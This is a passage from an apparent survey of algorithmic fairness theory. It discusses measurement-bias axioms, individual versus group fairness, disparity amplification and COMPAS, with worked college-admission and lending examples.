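- **What you see is what you get**: measurement has a distortion of at most some small ε.
- **We're all equal**: in the construct space, the distance between any two groups is less than some small ε.

One axiom is a claim about the test and the other is a claim about the applicants, so they can both be true or both be false, although people often present them as opposites. If both are true, the groups must also look alike in the data, so an observed gap shows that at least one axiom is false. Suppose group A averages 70 on the test and group B averages 50. The table gives four possibilities for the groups' true averages, and what happens in each case if the college keeps the observed gap in its decisions or removes it by raising B's scores.

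| True averages | What you see is what you get | We're all equal | Keep the gap | Remove the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70, B 50 | True | False | Correct | B gains 20 points too many |
| A 70, B 70 | False | True | B is 20 points too low | Correct |
| A 70, B 60 | False | False | B is 10 points too low | B gains 10 points too many |
| A 70, B 40 | False | False | B is already 10 points too high | B ends up 30 points too high |

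Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, call the axioms contradictory only after assuming an observed gap between the groups. When the groups look alike, both axioms can hold. Friedler and colleagues recognise such a case in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), where Dwork and others showed that if two groups have nearly the same distribution of attributes, treating similar individuals similarly also produces similar results for the groups. But equal scores do not prove either axiom. If the true averages were 70 for group A and 80 for group B, and the test took ten points off B's scores, both groups would average 70.

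### What each assumption guarantees

Friedler and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that, under the assumption "what you see is what you get", a mechanism that roughly preserves observed distances is fair. The proof adds up the errors from the test and the mechanism. For example, if two applicants differ by 2 points in ability, the test distorts distances by at most 3 points, and the mechanism distorts them by at most 1 more, then the applicants' final scores differ by at most 6.

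Theorem 4.3 is the counterpart for groups. Friedler and colleagues call a process nondiscriminatory if it has little group skew from the construct space to the decision space. Under "we're all equal", any mechanism that gives the groups nearly the same distribution of decisions, which is independence, is nondiscriminatory. The groups start within ε of each other and finish within ε′, so the distance between them cannot have changed by more than the larger of the two. The added noise keeps the denominator at δ or more, so the skew is at most

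$$\frac{\max(\varepsilon, \varepsilon')}{\delta}.$$

The proof does not depend on the test, so the guarantee holds no matter how biased the test is. It holds even if the college ignores the test and admits people by the last digit of their application number, as long as the digits are spread evenly across both groups.

Theorem 4.2 shows that if decisions come in separate categories, such as yes and no, no mechanism that uses every category is fair to individuals, even when the test is accurate. When applicants are lined up by ability, with neighbours at most one point apart, a college that admits at least one and refuses at least one must give two neighbours opposite decisions.

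This argument works only if some people on opposite sides of the cut-off have similar abilities. If everybody had an ability either below 50 or above 80, a cut-off of 65 would not separate anyone from a close neighbour. The published proof omits this condition. To obtain a close pair, it relies on the assumption that the mechanism never gives two people the same decision, which must be false when a college has thousands of applicants and only two possible decisions. The result also has little to do with "what you see is what you get", because people can be ranked by their true ability however the test measures it.

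Randomness offers a way round the theorem, and *Fairness Through Awareness* had already compared people's chances of each outcome instead of the outcomes themselves. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) analyses a simple version in which the decision-maker draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 and applies it to everyone. Applicants with scores of 0.64 and 0.65 then get different decisions only if the threshold lands between them, which has a 1% chance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) has a similar result for people who respond strategically to the rule. Under certain conditions, a threshold can be individually fair only if it is randomised. An applicant who scores just below the drawn threshold may still be dissatisfied with the decision.

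### Using the wrong mechanism

Friedler and colleagues use a counterexample to show what happens if the college picks a mechanism that doesn't suit its situation. As in the third row of the table, group A really is stronger on average, but the test exaggerates the difference. A mechanism that preserves distances carries the whole 20-point gap into the decisions, although only 10 points are real. A mechanism that equalises the groups removes the real 10 points too, and so discriminates against the stronger group.

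They conclude that under "what you see is what you get" only individual fairness mechanisms are fair, while under structural bias only group fairness mechanisms avoid discrimination. The second claim is too strong. Equalising the groups works if "we're all equal" is also true, but in the third row it leaves as large an error as doing nothing. The right correction there is to add ten points to B's scores, which is neither kind of mechanism.

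A college that knew about the ten missing points could restore them, and its corrected scores would preserve every true distance. Its process would then be fair to individuals and nondiscriminatory between groups, at least for graded decisions. So the two goals are compatible, and the college fails to reach them because it lacks information. (Friedler and colleagues mention work by Joseph and others that tries to learn a separate correction for each group.) Agreement about applicants' true ability would end this conflict. The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues are different, because the criteria in the loan example would still conflict even if the lender's critics agreed on exactly who would repay.

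Nobody has that agreement, so the argument still matters in practice. All four rows of the table produce the same test scores, so a mechanism that guarantees fairness would have to work in every row, and no mechanism does.

### Which people get which decision?

The measure of group skew also has a weakness. Friedler and colleagues compare a group before and after a mapping using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far apart the group's members are from one another. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2020), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, says this distance measures "something like the shape" of one set compared to another. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes it as a distance only "up to measure-preserving isometries", meaning that it cannot distinguish two groups if some rearrangement of one reproduces all the distances in the other.

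Suppose a college predicts each applicant's performance as 100 minus their true ability, so that the weakest applicants get the highest scores. The distances between applicants stay the same, both within and between groups, so the process has no distortion and no group skew. It also satisfies the definition of fairness despite reversing the ranking, because similar applicants still get similar scores.

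Less absurd cases cause the same problem. *Fairness Through Awareness* considers an organisation that recruits from economics without knowing that the most talented members of one group are in other fields. It can hire equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong people from that group. In another example from the paper, an employer deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to justify rejecting the group later. Friedler and colleagues reply that this employer only interviews the unqualified candidates and never hires them, so the discrimination is visible in the final decisions. This is a good answer for an employer who stops at interviews, but it doesn't cover one who hires the unqualified candidates.

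### Belief or stipulation?

Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of "we're all equal". A college might believe that the groups have equal ability, or it might accept that they differ but decide to treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their local schools. Friedler and colleagues connect the second reading to the economist John Roemer, who asks at what point in life society should equalize opportunities and after what point people should be held responsible for their own choices. They use a single axiom for both readings because the mathematical outcome is the same.

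A perfect test would make the difference between the readings clear. Suppose it showed that A really does average 70 in ability and B 60. This would prove wrong someone who believed that the groups were equal, but it would have no bearing on the view of someone who wanted the college to act as a social equaliser, and they might feel more strongly about it.

The two are mathematically alike only because the second person has changed the construct. If the college is judging ability at the time of admission, the groups are not equal and independence will violate the definition of fairness. The axiom is true only if the construct becomes something like the ability applicants would have had if they had all gone to equally good schools. Friedler and colleagues make this change when they describe a college that wants to equalise chances between social classes. A supporter and an opponent of independence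 then disagree about which quantity a college ought to judge, rather than making different assumptions about one quantity, and this looks much more like a disagreement about what fairness means.

The choice of construct can also make "what you see is what you get" true almost by definition. Dunkelau and Duong discuss software that predicts which students will need help to graduate. They accept that grading may be biased but argue that the axiom still applies, because final grades follow from earlier grades. They are right if the aim is to predict final grades, but the same records could be badly distorted if the aim is to find out which students have learned least.

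### Four spaces instead of three

The 2016 framework has no obvious place for separation, which compares decisions with recorded outcomes. In 2021 the same three researchers published a revision that distinguishes the features used to make a decision from the outcome the decision is meant to predict. Each has a construct version and an observed version, which makes four spaces. For the college, grit is a construct feature and an essay is an observed feature. Doing well at college is a construct outcome and first-year grades are an observed outcome. Either axiom can now apply to features, outcomes or both.

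In this version, anyone who uses equal error rates as a test of fairness assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Supporters of independence usually assume that the groups do not differ in the true outcome, so a gap in the records must be a mistake. The assumption about features depends on the algorithm. Training on unaltered data means trusting the features, while methods that change the data first usually rely on "we're all equal". *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), for example, replaces people's features with estimates of what they would have been if group membership had no effect on them. A designer can distrust the outcomes and trust the features without contradiction.

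The revision also contains the claim that calibration and equal error rates conflict only if the records are correct. Strictly, if the recorded base rates differ, the two criteria conflict on the records even if the records are wrong. But whether the conflict matters depends on whether the records are correct. If the true base rates are equal, both criteria could hold for the true outcomes, and the conflict comes from bad data.

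None of this explains the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive parity both rely on recorded arrests, so both sides made the same assumption about outcomes.

### Which criteria stop a disparity from growing?

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use a simpler measure to connect the axioms to the standard criteria. They look only at outcomes, and say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. For yes-or-no decisions, this means

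$$|P(D=1 \mid A) - P(D=1 \mid B)| > |P(Y'=1 \mid A) - P(Y'=1 \mid B)|,$$

where Y′ is the true outcome, as opposed to the recorded outcome Y. In their terms, an assumption motivates a criterion if every model that passes is free of amplification and every perfect model passes.

**Independence** never allows amplification, because it leaves no gap in the decisions. But a perfect model satisfies it only if "we're all equal" is true. Otherwise, any model that satisfies independence must make some errors. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay their loans, no lender that satisfies independence can be right more than 90% of the time, averaged over the two groups. With 100 applicants in each group, a lender could reach 90%, for instance, by approving only the 60 repayers in A, and the 40 repayers and 20 defaulters in B.

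**Separation** prevents amplification if the records are correct. For yes-or-no decisions, this follows from the formula used earlier to explain why independence and separation conflict. The gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by a number that is at most 1, so it can't be larger than the gap in base rates. In the loan example, the base rates differ by 20 points and the approval rates by 12. If the records are wrong, separation may not prevent amplification. Suppose again that 20 of the 60 recorded defaulters in B had actually repaid. The true base rates are then both 60%, but the lender's approval rates still differ by 12 points.

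**Predictive parity** fails under both assumptions. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy it while making decisions almost entirely by group. With the same base rates of 60% and 40%, a lender could approve 90% of A and 10% of B. It could select them so that, in each group, 62.5% of those approved and 37.5% of those refused would repay. The approval gap would be 80 percentage points, four times the repayment gap.

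**Calibration** does better, since it forces the gap in average scores to equal the gap in recorded base rates. But applying a threshold to calibrated scores can still split decisions by group, as with the lender who scored applicants on group membership alone. This can happen even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group would repay, and a lender gives everyone in one group a score of 0.50. In the other group, it gives 98% of people a score of 0.51 and the remaining 2%, who will certainly default, a score of 0. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.505 approves nearly all of one group and none of the other.

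These results offer a way to choose between the two sides in the COMPAS dispute. In Broward County, the racial gap was 24 percentage points in higher-risk scores and 12 points in recorded rearrests. At the cut-off for a higher-risk score, COMPAS therefore doubled the recorded disparity while roughly satisfying predictive parity. If arrests overstate the true difference in offending, COMPAS amplified that difference even more.

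But this counts against COMPAS only for someone who already thinks amplification is the right concern. A defender could reply that a single cut-off on an accurate score often widens gaps, because it turns small differences in risk near the cut-off into opposite decisions. Yeom and Tschantz do not claim that avoiding amplification is necessary or sufficient for fairness. They point out that if half of each group has the outcome, a model could be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other without amplifying anything. They also leave open whether some other idea of discrimination would support calibration or predictive parity. Reuben Binns, for example, had matched calibration with the assumption that "what you see is what you get".

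Their measure also doesn't depend on the direction of a gap. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender approves 40% of A and 60% of B, both gaps are 20 points, so there is no amplification by this measure.

### Mixtures of the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either axiom is often true in practice. They therefore introduce a number α between 0 and 1, which is the share of the recorded gap that reflects a real one. At α = 0 there is no real gap, and at α = 1 the real gap is as large as the recorded one. The matching test requires

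$$\text{gap in decisions} \le \alpha \times \text{gap in recorded outcomes}.$$

For the lender, the recorded gap is 20 points and the gap in approvals is 12, so it passes if α is at least 0.6. Someone who thinks half of the recorded gap is real will want the lender to cut the gap in approvals to 10 points, while someone who thinks three-quarters of it is real will accept the current gap. These two people can share an idea of fairness and disagree only about how much of the recorded gap is real.

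If α is too high, the lender may unknowingly amplify a disparity, and if α is too low, the lender loses accuracy. When half of the gap is real and the lender enforces full independence, its decisions can be at most 95% accurate.

*Matching Code and Law* (2017) had already proposed an algorithm that adjusts the scores themselves by moving each group's distribution towards a common one. A parameter θ sets how far the distributions move, from 0 for "what you see is what you get" to 1 for "we're all equal". If two groups average 70 and 50 and the common distribution averages 60, setting θ to one half moves the groups' averages to 65 and 55.

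Yeom and Tschantz recommend choosing α through "social research and public dialogue". Researchers might find out how much of a gap in arrests comes from policing. Public debate can't determine that, but it might settle whether courts should be predicting arrests at all. The range of α is also too narrow for some cases. In the fourth row of the table, the test hides part of a real gap, so α would have to be 1.5.

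### Differences that life creates

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates the two readings of "we're all equal" by adding another space for the potential people are born with. Experiences between birth and the decision, such as good or bad schooling, turn potential into actual ability. Hertweck and colleagues call the group differences that arise in this process "life's bias" and distinguish them from measurement bias. Groups might be equal in potential, in ability, in both or in neither. An employer who finds that one group has weaker qualifications can ask whether the CVs are misleading or whether the applicants had fewer chances to gain experience.

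On a literal reading of the 2016 framework, independence is right when measurement is biased and the groups have equal abilities. Independence would then be wrong whenever life's bias has made abilities unequal, however unjust the cause. Hertweck and colleagues think this view is morally incomplete, because people are no more responsible for the schools they attended than for a faulty test. If one justifies a correction, the other should too. Their broader rule requires independence if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

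Applying this rule requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities for which people are not responsible, would call much of life's bias unjust. John Rawls's theory permits more inequality, as long as it does not come from social class and it benefits the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues also consider parents who read bedtime stories to their children. If the habit is more common in one culture than in another, it could produce a difference between groups that some philosophers would not consider unjust.

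They then argue against their own rule. In their first counterexample, all babies have the same inborn risk of a severe disease, but discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop the disease. A treatment before birth prevents the disease but causes recurrent migraines. The rule requires independence here, but a perfect predictor would violate it by selecting more babies from the polluted area for treatment. Yet nobody has reason to want a different decision, because babies who would become ill are better off with the treatment and the others are better off without it.

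The second counterexample concerns rescue drones in a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because of a mild, innocent preference for living near their own group. Sending the drones to the city saves the most lives, but gives people there perhaps ten times the suburban chance of rescue. No bias or injustice produced this difference, so the rule gives no reason for independence. Yet Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness calls for more equal chances, even if this has to be balanced against the number of lives saved.

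The medical case is the stronger of the two, as they acknowledge. It refutes the rule as a general principle, but it depends on a treatment that people want only if they need it. Most applicants want the loan or the college place whatever the prediction, so a narrower rule for such goods might hold. Hertweck and colleagues answer that a place at an overly demanding college can also do harm. The drone case is less convincing as an argument about groups. A person stranded in the suburbs seems to have the same claim to a fair chance of rescue whichever group their neighbours belong to, and equal rates between the groups would only be a consequence of respecting that claim.

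## Does fairness to individuals conflict with fairness to groups?

A college that adds points to group B's test scores may admit someone from B and refuse someone from A with a higher mark. The refused applicant can complain that similar people got different decisions. If the college stops adding points, that complaint goes away, but the gap between the groups comes back. The complaint assumes that the two applicants really were similar, which the college's correction assumes is false. Much technical work nonetheless treats this as a conflict between two kinds of fairness and looks for a compromise.

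### Similar people, similar chances

The standard statement of individual fairness comes from *Fairness Through Awareness*, which applies the condition already given for scores to people's chances of a positive decision. Two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them, which runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are completely unalike for the task. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may have chances of admission that differ by at most five percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition, the mathematical name for a limit on how fast an output can change with its input. (With more than two possible outcomes, the difference in treatment is half the sum of the differences in the chance of each.)

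A decision-maker can always meet the condition by giving everybody the same chance. To avoid such useless rules, the paper has the decision-maker choose the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. A linear program can find this rule. The decision-maker can influence what counts as a loss but typically not the metric. A regulator might impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and it would be open to public discussion.

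### When does individual fairness produce parity?

Suppose a college's applicants have test scores that follow a bell curve in each group. Group A averages 1100 and group B averages 1000, both with a standard deviation of 200. With a cut-off of 1300, the college admits 15.9% of A and 6.7% of B.

A fixed cut-off gives opposite decisions to applicants with nearly equal scores, so suppose the college instead holds a lottery in which the chance of admission rises gradually with the score. Suppose also that the metric counts each point as a distance of 0.001. We can pair each applicant in B with one in A who scored 100 points more, because the two curves have the same shape. The partners are 0.1 apart, so their chances differ by at most ten percentage points, and so do the two groups' admission rates.

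*Fairness Through Awareness* proves the general version. The gap in rates can't exceed the Wasserstein distance between the groups, here called the Earthmover distance:

$$|P(D=1 \mid G=A) - P(D=1 \mid G=B)| \le d_{EM}(A, B).$$

If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that meets the condition has a gap exactly this large. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate parity only when the groups are close together. When they are far apart, parity may still hold, as in a lottery with equal chances for all, but individual fairness doesn't guarantee it. The bound also depends on the scale of the metric. If each point counted as 0.005, the bound for the same two groups would be 50 percentage points, which rules out very little.

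An example in the paper shows what can happen when the groups are far apart. A minority makes up a tenth of the population. The metric sorts everybody into a low-credit cluster and a high-credit cluster, with people very similar inside a cluster and very different across clusters. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. A lender shows some people an advertisement with better loan terms. If the chance of seeing it is q₀ in the low-credit cluster and q₁ in the other, parity requires

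$$0.9\,q_0 + 0.1\,q_1 = 0.1\,q_0 + 0.9\,q_1,$$

which is true only if q₀ = q₁. A lender that wants both parity and individual fairness has to ignore credit altogether.

Giving up parity, though, would let a lender who dislikes the minority send the low-credit cluster an insulting message instead of the less generous offer. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, yet the lender would still be treating similar people alike.

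The paper suggests two ways to resolve the conflict. The lender can insist on parity and apply the Lipschitz condition only within each group, while trying to keep the disruption between groups small. Or it can change the metric so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, even if their records differ. The rationale would be that the original metric misses potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

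### Equal error rates by lottery

Common methods of achieving group fairness can violate the condition even within a single group. In 2016, Hardt and others proposed a way to equalise error rates by post-processing, which means adjusting a finished model's output without retraining it. The lender sets two cut-offs for each group, approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for the people in between, who all have the same chance of approval.

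Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied this method to US credit scores from 2003. A white applicant with a score of 25 and one with 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being barely riskier than the one with 25. Black applicants whose scores fell between their group's two cut-offs had a 97.2% chance, and no white applicant was assigned that probability.

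To fix this, they replace the flat lottery with a probability curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one, with the same average. Accuracy changed by at most 0.016 percentage points, and error rates stayed almost equal across groups. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times more likely to get a loan than the one with 25, depending on the curve.

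The remedy is only partial. A continuous curve can still be very steep, and one of the curves for black applicants rises at up to 42 percentage points per point of credit score. Hispanic applicants keep a single cut-off at 30, where their chance still jumps from 0 to 1. Most importantly, Small and colleagues assume that two people from different protected groups are never similar. Their method therefore smooths out differences in treatment among white applicants and among black applicants, but does not address a complaint by an applicant in one group about the treatment of an applicant in the other.

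### How general is the incompatibility?

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 16 works that deal with both kinds of fairness. The most common technique is to train a model to minimise a sum of penalties:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_G \times \text{group disparity} + \lambda_I \times \text{individual inconsistency}.$$

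The designer sets the two weights, λ_G and λ_I, but the review found little guidance on how to choose them. Researchers tested most of the methods on the same few datasets, including COMPAS, and only 56% of the methods have public code.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe individual and group fairness as mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases. They give an argument for the case where group fairness means independence. If a model's predictions violate independence, the smallest correction that restores it must treat the groups differently. At least two people who had the same prediction will then get different ones. The distance between them was zero, so the corrected model violates the Lipschitz condition.

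The theorem they cite is narrower than the general claim. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, consider only the most accurate predictions for a given level of disparity, because a constant prediction would satisfy both requirements but be useless. They prove that, under mild assumptions, these predictions violate the Lipschitz condition unless parity held before the correction. But they also consider a looser form of individual fairness, which requires people who start within ε of each other to end within δ. This form can be compatible with parity.

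In the college's test, if the groups are the same size, the smallest correction that produces parity lowers every score in A by 50 points and raises every score in B by 50. An applicant from A and an applicant from B who had the same score are now 100 points apart, but the strict condition allows no distance between them. Applicants who started within 20 points of each other end up at most 120 points apart, so a looser rule that they must end within 150 points would permit the correction, but a rule that they must end within 50 points would not.

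Both arguments use a measure of similarity that does not depend on group, so two applicants with the same score count as identical even if one faced obstacles that the other did not. Anyone who thinks those obstacles are relevant to similarity can accept the proofs and still deny that the corrected decisions are unfair to individuals.

### Binns's argument

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, builds a case that the conflict is not between principles at all. It has four steps:

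1. People usually defend individual fairness by appeal to consistency, the principle of treating like cases alike. They defend group fairness by appeal to egalitarianism, often in the form that nobody should be worse off through bad luck.
2. Consistency requires nothing until someone decides which features make two cases alike. Applicants from different groups count as alike only if one ignores their group, and consistency gives no reason to ignore it.
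3. To decide which features matter, one needs a view of what people are responsible for. If two applicants have the same exam mark but one took the exam in a second language, a college could reasonably judge that applicant to be the more able.
4. A similarity metric can therefore contain egalitarian corrections, and a group criterion can be consistent. The two principles don't conflict.

In practice, he argues, people should first agree on why the groups differ. Whatever they decide, they will find suitable measures of both individual and group fairness.

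| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

A bank might find that women have worse repayment records because its clerks were more lenient with men who paid late. It could adjust the women's records before comparing applicants, or it could equalise approval rates for men and women (statistical parity). Either way, a man could lose a loan to a woman whose original record looks worse than his, and he could not call this unfair without disputing the bank's explanation of the records. The familiar conflict arises when someone judges fairness to individuals by the unadjusted records and fairness to groups by statistical parity, because these measures assume opposite explanations of the gap between men's and women's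 records.

This appears to contradict Friedler and colleagues, who match individual fairness with "what you see is what you get" and group fairness with "we're all equal". (Binns writes that they did not relate their assumptions to the two kinds of fairness, but they did.) The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Friedler and colleagues describe one mechanism that preserves observed distances and another that equalises the groups' decisions. These correspond to the top left and bottom right cells of the table, and Binns adds the other two. His adjusted metric is also similar to their definition of a fair process, since it is meant to estimate the true distances between people, which the data distort.

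Binns argues that even individual fairness judges people as members of groups, and so is a kind of group fairness with very small groups. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, based on how such people behaved in the past, so an applicant with good grades and a score of 1300 is judged as a member of the group with those features. Truly individual justice would require considering each case afresh, including facts the model leaves out.

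He is right that both kinds of model generalise, but people may have good reason to object to some generalisations more than others. An applicant might accept being judged with others who got the same exam results and still object to being judged with others of the same race. Complaints about individual and group fairness may also need different evidence. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Two people are enough to show a violation of the Lipschitz condition, whereas showing a violation of parity requires the rates for whole groups.

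### Do the matching measures really agree?

We can check the second row of the table with the college's test scores. Binns gives the example of a college that thinks disadvantage lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points, so it treats a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. If the college here adds 100 points to every score in B, both groups have the same distribution, and the cut-off of 1300 admits 15.9% of each. The decisions then satisfy both parity and individual fairness under the adjusted metric, except for the jump at the cut-off, which affects applicants in both groups. An applicant in A who scored 1290 and lost a place to someone in B who scored 1210 has no grounds for complaint unless they dispute the 100-point adjustment.

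The agreement depends on the groups' scores having the same spread. If the standard deviation in B is 150 instead of 200, adding 100 points still makes the averages equal, but only 9.1% of B reach 1300. To get parity, the college has to admit people from B with raw scores down to 1150, or 1250 after the adjustment. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the college then admits about 67 more people from B, while refusing 68 people in A with adjusted scores between 1250 and 1300. Even if everyone involved accepts that disadvantage lowers scores by 100 points, the college still has to choose between the two measures.

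Binns could answer that the college has used the wrong adjustment. If it converts each score s in B to

$$1100 + \tfrac{4}{3}(s - 1000),$$

the distributions match exactly and parity holds at every cut-off. But this formula adds 150 points to a score of 1150 and only 50 points to a score of 850, so the college would have to believe that disadvantage costs stronger applicants more. Someone who thinks that true ability has the same distribution in both groups has a reason to believe something like this, since the narrower spread must then be a distortion too. Someone with evidence of a flat loss of 100 points does not.

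Intermediate views cause a similar problem. If the college attributes half of the 100-point gap to injustice and half to personal choices, it adds 50 points to each score in B. With the original spread of 200, 10.6% of B then pass. Neither group measure in the table corresponds to this result. Halving the gap in admission rates doesn't match it either, because that would reduce the gap from 9.2 percentage points to 4.6, while the adjusted scores leave a gap of 5.3.

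In the first row, calibration can conflict with the unadjusted metric. Suppose that, at every test score, applicants from B are less likely to graduate than applicants from A, and that everyone attributes this to personal choices. A prediction based only on the test score will then be too optimistic about B relative to A, so it fails calibration. A well-calibrated prediction that uses group membership can correct this, but it treats two people with the same test score differently, which is unfair under the unadjusted metric. Binns claims only that a calibrated model would probably not favour one of two equally qualified applicants if other things are equal, which they are not here.

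So agreement about why the groups differ can settle the complaint of the applicant who scored 1290, which means this part of the conflict came from a hidden assumption. But it doesn't always settle which measure to use. A similarity metric determines how two people compare, and applying it satisfies parity only if the adjusted scores put the same share of each group above the cut-off. That depends on the applicants, and agreeing about why the groups differ doesn't guarantee it.

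### Who decides which people are similar?

Adjusting the metric is also a little too easy. According to Duke University lecture slides on the Lipschitz condition, any decision rule is fair under some metric. A college that may keep adjusting its metric until parity holds will always succeed, but individual fairness then doesn't constrain its decisions. The reconciliation is meaningful only if the college has independent grounds for the adjustment.

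Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that these grounds must be moral. He imagines two universities. At the first, a model learns to prefer white applicants, which makes its predictions more accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so its metric might treat a white applicant with 1400 and a black applicant with 1250 as similar. Both universities use race, and for each there is a metric that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. We need a prior judgement about when it is fair to consider race to say that the first is unfair and the second is fair or less unfair. Individual fairness can't supply that judgement, so Fleisher concludes that it can't be the definition of fairness.

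This supports Binns's second and third steps. It also makes his conclusion less comforting, because people who disagree about fairness will now disagree about the metric.

Some researchers hope to avoid the difficulty by asking many people which applicants are similar and learning a metric from their answers. Fleisher objects that human bias is often systematic. If most judges undervalue applicants from B by 50 points, averaging a thousand answers will reproduce the error instead of cancelling it.

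Individual fairness faces two further objections even with a good metric. The first is that it isn't sufficient for fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people alike, and so does a court that raises everybody's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher points out that an applicant who called the universal rejection unfair would not seem to be misusing the word, which counts against the reply that these policies are bad or unjust but not unfair. The second objection is that some values have no common scale. A college might be unable to rank a gifted musician against a gifted mathematician, even if one of them had a slightly better exam result. If so, no single number can express how far apart the two applicants are.

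The condition isn't obviously necessary for fairness either. Fleisher mentions work by Johnson and Jordan, who note that a similar principle in law would forbid sharp age limits. A minimum driving age treats two people born a day apart differently even if they are otherwise alike, yet few would call it unfair to the younger one.

Fleisher advises using individual and group measures together, because a group measure can reveal an unnoticed bias in the similarity metric. This is sensible, but it is in tension with Binns's approach, because parity can check the metric only if the college did not build the metric to produce parity.

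### Can base rates replace the similarity metric?

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, thinks the problem of finding a similarity metric has no solution. If we use machine learning to find the features that best predict the outcome, and call people similar when they match on those, then a second algorithm decides whether the first is fair, and something has to ensure that the second is fair too. Several equally accurate models may also rely on different features, and so give different metrics, with no principled way to choose among them. Eva argues that letting people pick the metric that applies to them wouldn't help, because someone with an optimistic view of racial politics might pick one that cannot detect racial bias.

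His alternative applies the Lipschitz idea to groups. Individuals have no natural measure of similarity for a task such as predicting who will like the next James Bond film, but groups do, namely the share of each group that will like it. The average scores of two groups should therefore differ by no more than their base rates:

$$|\bar{S}_A - \bar{S}_B| \le |p_A - p_B|.$$

In the loan example, with base rates of 60% and 40%, the average scores could be at most 0.2 apart. Base rate tracking also requires them to be at least 0.2 apart, so the gap must be exactly 0.2. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base rate tracking is subject to the same kind of impossibility as calibration, although it is strictly weaker.

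Base rates are much easier to find than a similarity metric, but using them this way still requires the moral judgement that a difference in outcomes, whatever its cause, justifies an equal difference in scores. That judgement belongs in the first row of Binns's table. Eva would consider the cause at a later stage, since a lender can start from a fair prediction and still give a disadvantaged group preferential treatment in its decisions. This separation is coherent, but it does not settle the original dispute about the decisions.

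A group average also can't show who received which score. If a lender swaps the scores of a reliable and an unreliable applicant in group B, the average doesn't change. Eva accepts this but replies that the Lipschitz condition can detect the swap only with a metric that nobody has, that the swap is not unfair to B as a group, and that if the lender makes many swaps, other group criteria such as equal error rates will reveal them.

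The last reply works only for large numbers. If B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 would repay, giving one loan to an applicant who would default instead of one who would repay raises the false negative rate by a quarter of a percentage point and the false positive rate by less than that. No audit of group rates would detect such a small change. The case also depends very little on the choice of similarity metric. The two applicants are in the same group, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give disadvantage, and if their credit records are far apart, almost any reasonable metric would show that the lender gave the loan to the wrong one.

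## How can errors in data and labels create or hide a conflict?

A lender can calculate base rates from its own files without any similarity metric, but the files may be wrong. Data can mislead in at least four ways:

- **Biased labels.** The recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group than for another, as when one branch writes down late payments as defaults.
- **Outcomes seen only for some people.** A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.
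- **A label that stands for the wrong thing.** The records are accurate, but they describe something other than what the decision-maker cares about.
- **Noisy features.** The facts about each person are imprecise, even if they are equally imprecise in every group.

These faults are common in the data used to study fairness. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 standard datasets and judged that 69% had a noisy or poorly defined label and 85% covered only a selected part of the relevant population.

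### Wrong labels in the loan records

Suppose again that the branch serving group B recorded 20 repayers as defaulters, and that the lender had approved 8 of those 20. The lender's decisions stay the same, but most of the measures change.

| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| All applicants approved | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Repayers approved | 80% | 80% | 66.7% |
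| Defaulters approved | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% | 90.9% |

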